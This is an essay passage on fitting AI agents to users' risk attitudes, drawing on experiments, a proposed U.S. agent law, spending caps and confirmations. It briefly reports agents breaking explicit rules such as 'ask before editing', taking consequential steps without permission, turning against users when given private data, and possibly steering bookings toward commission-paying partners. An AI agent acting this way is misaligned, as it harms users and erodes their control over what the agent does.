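In an OpenAI-funded report for the research group Rethink Priorities, Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two ways to set an agent's risk attitude. A proxy agent represents its user and copies her attitude. An off-the-shelf tool is meant to produce good results, so its developer fixes its attitude or keeps it within narrow limits.

The case for copying the user's risk attitudes is strongest when the agent speaks for its user, as a lawyer or a personal assistant does. An agent that sends emails in Nadia's name misrepresents her if it takes risks she would not take. For an agent that only carries out tasks, the case depends on why risk attitudes matter to people. Suppose an adviser makes a reckless bet with Nadia's retirement savings and wins, leaving her slightly richer than a safe investment would have. She has lost nothing if caution is only her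 way of getting money, but if she also cares about keeping her savings out of danger, the adviser has deprived her of something she values.

Agents that act as proxies for their users also need limits. Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that a self-driving car should not copy an owner who drives 30 miles an hour over the speed limit. They also note that a financial adviser can't stop a client from putting all his savings into cryptocurrency but doesn't have to help.

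They are cautious about how precisely anyone can measure one person's risk attitude, because hypothetical choices don't predict real ones and different methods give inconsistent results. They suggest sorting users into a few general risk classes as a starting point. That may be precise enough, since in the earlier example of users whose figures ranged from 30 to 50, three well-spaced agents reduced the average gap between user and agent to 1.7 points. But users would need a description of each class to pick the right one, which the label could provide.

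### Teaching an agent by choices or by instructions

In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, the economists Keaton Ellis and Wanying Huang tested how well an agent can learn a person's attitude to risk. They analysed the answers of 267 American adults, who each chose between two lotteries 13 times, wrote instructions for an agent that would make similar choices for them, and later made 13 new choices. Two agents running on Claude Opus 4.5 tried to predict the new choices, one using only the person's first 13 choices and the other using only the instructions. The agents' picks could determine a person's bonus, so people had a reason to write useful instructions.

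| Basis for the prediction | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| No information about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| The person's 13 choices | 74% |
| A standard economic model fitted to the 13 choices | 75% |

The three-point advantage of choices over written instructions is too consistent to be due to chance, but neither method fits the agent closely to the person. Out of 13 new choices, an agent that knew nothing about the person got about 4.6 wrong, and one that had seen the person's past choices got about 3.4 wrong. Two of the 13 were easy because one lottery was plainly better or paid much more on average. On the other 11, the agent that had seen the past choices was right about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

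Some of the errors were probably unavoidable, since people don't always choose the same way twice. Many may also have been harmless, because a wrong prediction does little harm when a person barely prefers one lottery to the other. The match rate counts every error equally, so it doesn't measure how much worse off the agents would have left people.

Fitting an agent to a user need not take long. Two of a person's past choices predicted new ones as well as their written instructions did, provided the two choices did not come from the easy pairs. Ellis and Huang think the instructions performed worse largely because people have difficulty putting their preferences into words. People wrote 239 characters on average, while Claude's descriptions of the same people averaged 1,546 and nearly closed the gap.

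An agent based on past choices worked better for 46% of people and one based on instructions for 28%, while the rest did equally well with both. People couldn't tell which group they were in, so they did not reliably delegate to the better agent. Those who picked the agent with their instructions expected it to do better, but on average it did worse. Those who picked the agent based on their past choices were right on average that it would do better, but they greatly overestimated by how much. A company could therefore try both methods on a few of Nadia's later choices and keep the one that predicts them better. It should not ask her which method suits her.

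A fitted agent may still have dispositions of its own. Ellis and Huang also gave agents both the choices and the instructions. When the two pointed to different lotteries, the agent running on Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time, and one running on GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. Two companies could therefore collect the same information about Nadia and still build agents that choose differently for her.

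The experiment also favoured fitting, because the new lotteries closely resembled the old ones. The insurance and retirement choices of Alcoa's employees were only weakly correlated, so an agent that learned from Nadia's lottery choices may not be able to predict how she wants her savings invested. It should learn from choices about savings instead.

### Unequal skill at giving instructions

People who want the same thing also get very different results from the agents they instruct. Imas, Lee and Misra show this in *Agentic Interactions* (2026), where participants wrote instructions for agents that negotiated the price of a used Toyota Camry. The seller could get $18,000 elsewhere and the buyer could find a similar car for $22,000, so there was $4,000 to divide. Everyone wrote instructions for both roles and earned a bonus that rose with the gains their agents won. They could run as many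 practice negotiations as they liked before submitting their instructions.

The results varied at least as much as when people negotiated for themselves. The text of the instructions explained about 63% of the variation, and the writers' personal characteristics about 17%. More capable models made little difference. Imas and colleagues use the term "machine fluency" for the ability to get an agent to pursue one's goals, and warn that it could become a new source of inequality. An agent that wins 60% of the $4,000 earns its user $800 more than one that wins 40%.

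This is a problem for the label as well as for fitting by instructions. If a label tells Nadia that her agent gives away too much in a negotiation, she still has to write an instruction that fixes it. She wouldn't have to write one if the agent were fitted to her choices, or if she could press a button with a ready-made instruction.

### Copying mistakes

An agent that copies Nadia's choices may also copy mistakes she would want it to correct. Ellis and Huang's measure can't detect this, because it counts a copied mistake as a success.

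Some of their lotteries tested for a well-known inconsistency. Many people prefer a sure 30 euros to an 80% chance of 45 euros. When both chances are cut to a quarter of their size, to 25% for 30 euros and 20% for 45, many of the same people switch to the larger prize. Under the standard economic theory of choice, reducing both chances by the same factor shouldn't change anyone's preference. Three quarters of participants showed at least one reversal of this general kind. Past choices had the largest advantage over instructions among people with the most reversals, perhaps because their preferences were the hardest to describe. Some philosophers, however, have built theories of rational choice that allow such reversals.

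A habit can be more clearly a mistake when it is repeated many times. Suppose Nadia always pays 10 euros to insure a 100-euro purchase that has a 4% chance of breaking. An agent that copies her through 100 such purchases spends 1,000 euros to avoid an average loss of 400. She would be worse off without the insurance only if more than ten items broke, and the chance of that is less than one in 300 if the breakages are independent. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a similar conflict in retirement saving. Someone who always picks the safe investment will probably have much less money in retirement, which she may also want to avoid.

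Time preference raises the same difficulty. If Nadia is present-biased, she would spend airline points worth 150 euros today rather than wait for them to be worth 200, even though she would plan to wait if both dates were years away. An agent trained on what she does would spend the points, while one trained on what she plans would keep them.

One solution is for the agent to copy her by default but point out a habit once it becomes expensive. It could tell her that she has paid 1,000 euros for insurance and would have claimed 400, then ask whether to continue. She would decide which habits are mistakes. The agent should also ask again from time to time, because people change. In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, the law professor Ellen Goodman (2026) quotes a warning by Bartholomew and Becher that an agent trained on past shopping could become "a machine for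 freezing the self".

Fitting also requires personal data, which can make an agent serve its user worse. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) tested agents that could read a user's inbox or profile before recommending items from a pool of 200 at widely varying prices. It reports that agents with private information can become misaligned with users even when instructed to act in the user's best interest. A company should therefore compare a fitted agent with an unfitted one rather than assume that more information about Nadia produces better choices for her.

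### A legal duty to act in the user's interest

The law could instead require the agent to serve its user and let the company work out how. The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (S. 5051), a U.S. Senate bill, would do this for agents that people use on large online platforms. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, introduced it on July 21, 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine calls it one of the first serious federal efforts to regulate consumer agents.

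The bill would let people choose an agent to shop, manage accounts and make other decisions for them on such platforms, which would have to admit outside agents on fair terms. In the discussion draft that Senator Warner's office published in June, a large platform is one with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in a month. An agent would have these duties:

- It must not benefit itself at the user's expense.
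- It must not cause the user reasonably foreseeable harm.
- It must follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations.
- It must act with the care, skill and diligence of an ordinarily prudent person.
- It must protect the user's data and not use them for advertising, profiling or sale.
- It must keep records of its actions and show them to the user on request.

Users could not waive these duties. Companies would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, before their agents could use the platforms' new interfaces. Under the June draft, a company could register by declaring that it complies, and the FTC or an approved certifier would evaluate the registration within 180 days. A certified company would be presumed to comply, though an opponent could rebut that presumption. A certifier could not get most of its revenue from any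 single agent company or platform. The FTC could remove companies from the register and count each affected user as a separate violation when setting fines.

The bill is still a proposal. It went to the Senate's commerce committee. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on January 3, 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it.

Duties of loyalty have an advantage over a label because they apply whether or not users read anything. They also address conflicts of interest, which a label's lines about risk, time or fairness would not reveal. But they don't settle who pays when an agent makes an honest mistake. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of an agent that is told to "book a good hotel in New York" and makes a much more expensive booking than the user expected.

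### How a court would judge loyalty

Suppose these duties applied to Nadia's investment agent. She tells it to invest her savings sensibly, it picks portfolio B, and she loses a third of her money in the first year. If returns follow a bell curve, a loss that large happens in about one year in ten. The company earned nothing extra from B, so the agent did not favour the company over her. The word "sensibly" fits both portfolios, and a prudent person might have chosen either. Losses are foreseeable with almost any investment, so a court could not treat every foreseeable loss as a breach.

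The agent would probably win, although B was a poor choice for Nadia. The duties would cover disloyalty and recklessness, but most mismatches involve neither. To find a breach, the court would need evidence of the risk she wanted or had reason to expect. The agent's records would show what it did, but not her preferences unless the agent had asked about them. Requiring companies to ask users about their preferences before an agent makes a large investment would therefore make the duty much easier to enforce.

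Goodman also points out that an agent has to infer what its user wants, and that a plausible but mistaken inference may be hard to distinguish from favouring the company. There are no reliable records of why an agent acted. The distinction matters more under the bill described in the *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* from Senator Warner's office, because the bill would potentially allow agents to earn affiliate commissions as long as they don't put their own interests above the user's.

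Repeated tests could help show disloyalty that no single booking can prove. Suppose an agent books a partner's hotel on 400 of 1,000 simulated trips when its company earns a commission, and on 250 of 1,000 otherwise identical trips when the company earns nothing. That difference is far too large to be chance. A court could also use the same tests to check whether an agent is generally bolder than its company claimed.

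A label could therefore support a duty of loyalty even if Nadia never read it. If the label gave "a sure 33 to 40" for savings and the agent invested like one that would take a sure 48, she could argue that the agent had violated her reasonable expectations. But under the June draft, users can't waive a company's duties by consenting, so printing "bold" on a label would not excuse a reckless agent.

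### Spending caps and confirmations

Nadia can also limit what her agent does without knowing its dispositions. A spending cap works best against large errors. If she lets the agent invest only 5,000 of her 20,000 euros, a mismatch affects a quarter as much money, but she still has to decide what to do with the rest. A cap does little about smaller errors, though. A 9,000-euro limit on the used car would not stop an agent from paying 8,500 when harder bargaining would have brought the price down to 8,200.

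Confirmations suit steps that are hard to reverse, such as paying for a non-refundable flight. In their classification of users' complaints, Mittal and colleagues list both taking a consequential step without permission and asking when the agent should clearly have gone ahead. Suppose Nadia's agent makes 200 purchases a year and each confirmation takes her 30 seconds. Confirming every purchase would take 100 minutes. If 12 of them cost more than 100 euros or are non-refundable, confirming only those would take six minutes, and she would be more likely to look at each one.

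Agents also sometimes break explicit rules such as "ask before editing", which Mittal and colleagues list as another kind of failure. So a cap or confirmation rule is safer if the bank or payment service enforces it than if the agent is only told to follow it.

A confirmation would reveal more if it offered a choice. Nadia's agent could show her a flight with a 45-minute connection for 180 euros beside one with a two-hour connection for 210. She would see the risk the agent was about to take, and the agent would learn about her preferences from her answer. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, two well-chosen answers were as informative as written instructions, so a few such confirmations might make later ones unnecessary for similar trips.

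### Labels for software to read

Nadia could answer a few questions once and let her phone check her answers against each agent's machine-readable card.

Software can also reduce errors in a person's answers. Suppose an agent's figure is 40, and Nadia's phone warns her if her answer is more than 5 points away. Her answers vary around her true figure with a standard deviation of 5. If her true figure is 41, the agent suits her well, but a single answer will cause a false alarm about 33% of the time. If her true figure is 50, the phone will miss the mismatch about 16% of the time. Averaging four independent answers would reduce these rates to about 6% and 2%. Collecting four answers is hard with a label on a screen, but software could do it over several weeks.

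This approach still depends on accurate figures for each agent and on unbiased software. A phone maker that sells its own agent would have a reason to warn users about competitors' agents more often than about its own. A public register like the one in the AI AGENT Act would be a convenient place for the figures, and the duty of loyalty could cover the software that reads them.

### Comparing the remedies

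The remedies ask different things of the user, and they reach different causes of over-delegation: overrated skill, hidden dispositions, misjudged effort and shifting blame.

| Remedy | What the user must do | What someone must measure | Causes it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Read it and know her own preference | The agent's disposition | Hidden disposition |
| Fitted agent | Make some choices or write instructions | The user's preferences, and how well the agent follows them | Hidden disposition, and it reduces the harm from the last two |
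| Standard agent within limits | Accept the default or pick a class | The agent's disposition | Hidden disposition, if extreme |
| Duty of loyalty | Complain if something goes wrong | Whether the agent favours its company or is careless | Overrated skill, in part |
| Spending cap | Set an amount | Whether the cap holds | None, but it limits the loss from all four |
| Confirmation | Pay attention each time | Whether the agent asks when it should | Hidden disposition and overrated skill, if she notices the problem |
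| Machine-read label | Answer some questions once | The agent's disposition and the user's preferences | Hidden disposition |

An agent fitted to Nadia is the strongest alternative to a label for a disposition she can't see, because it improves the result even when she pays no attention. But the fit is only as good as the company's knowledge of her, and a new user has no history. Until the agent has learned enough about her, its default disposition still determines its choices, and a label can describe that default.

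A label could also show how well the agent fits its user. It might state that "this agent stays within 3 points of the setting you choose" instead of reporting one fixed attitude to risk. Every user would want this number to be smaller, as with a fee, so it would avoid the main weakness of a risk label. Testers could measure it by giving the agent many settings and checking its choices, without collecting any data about Nadia.
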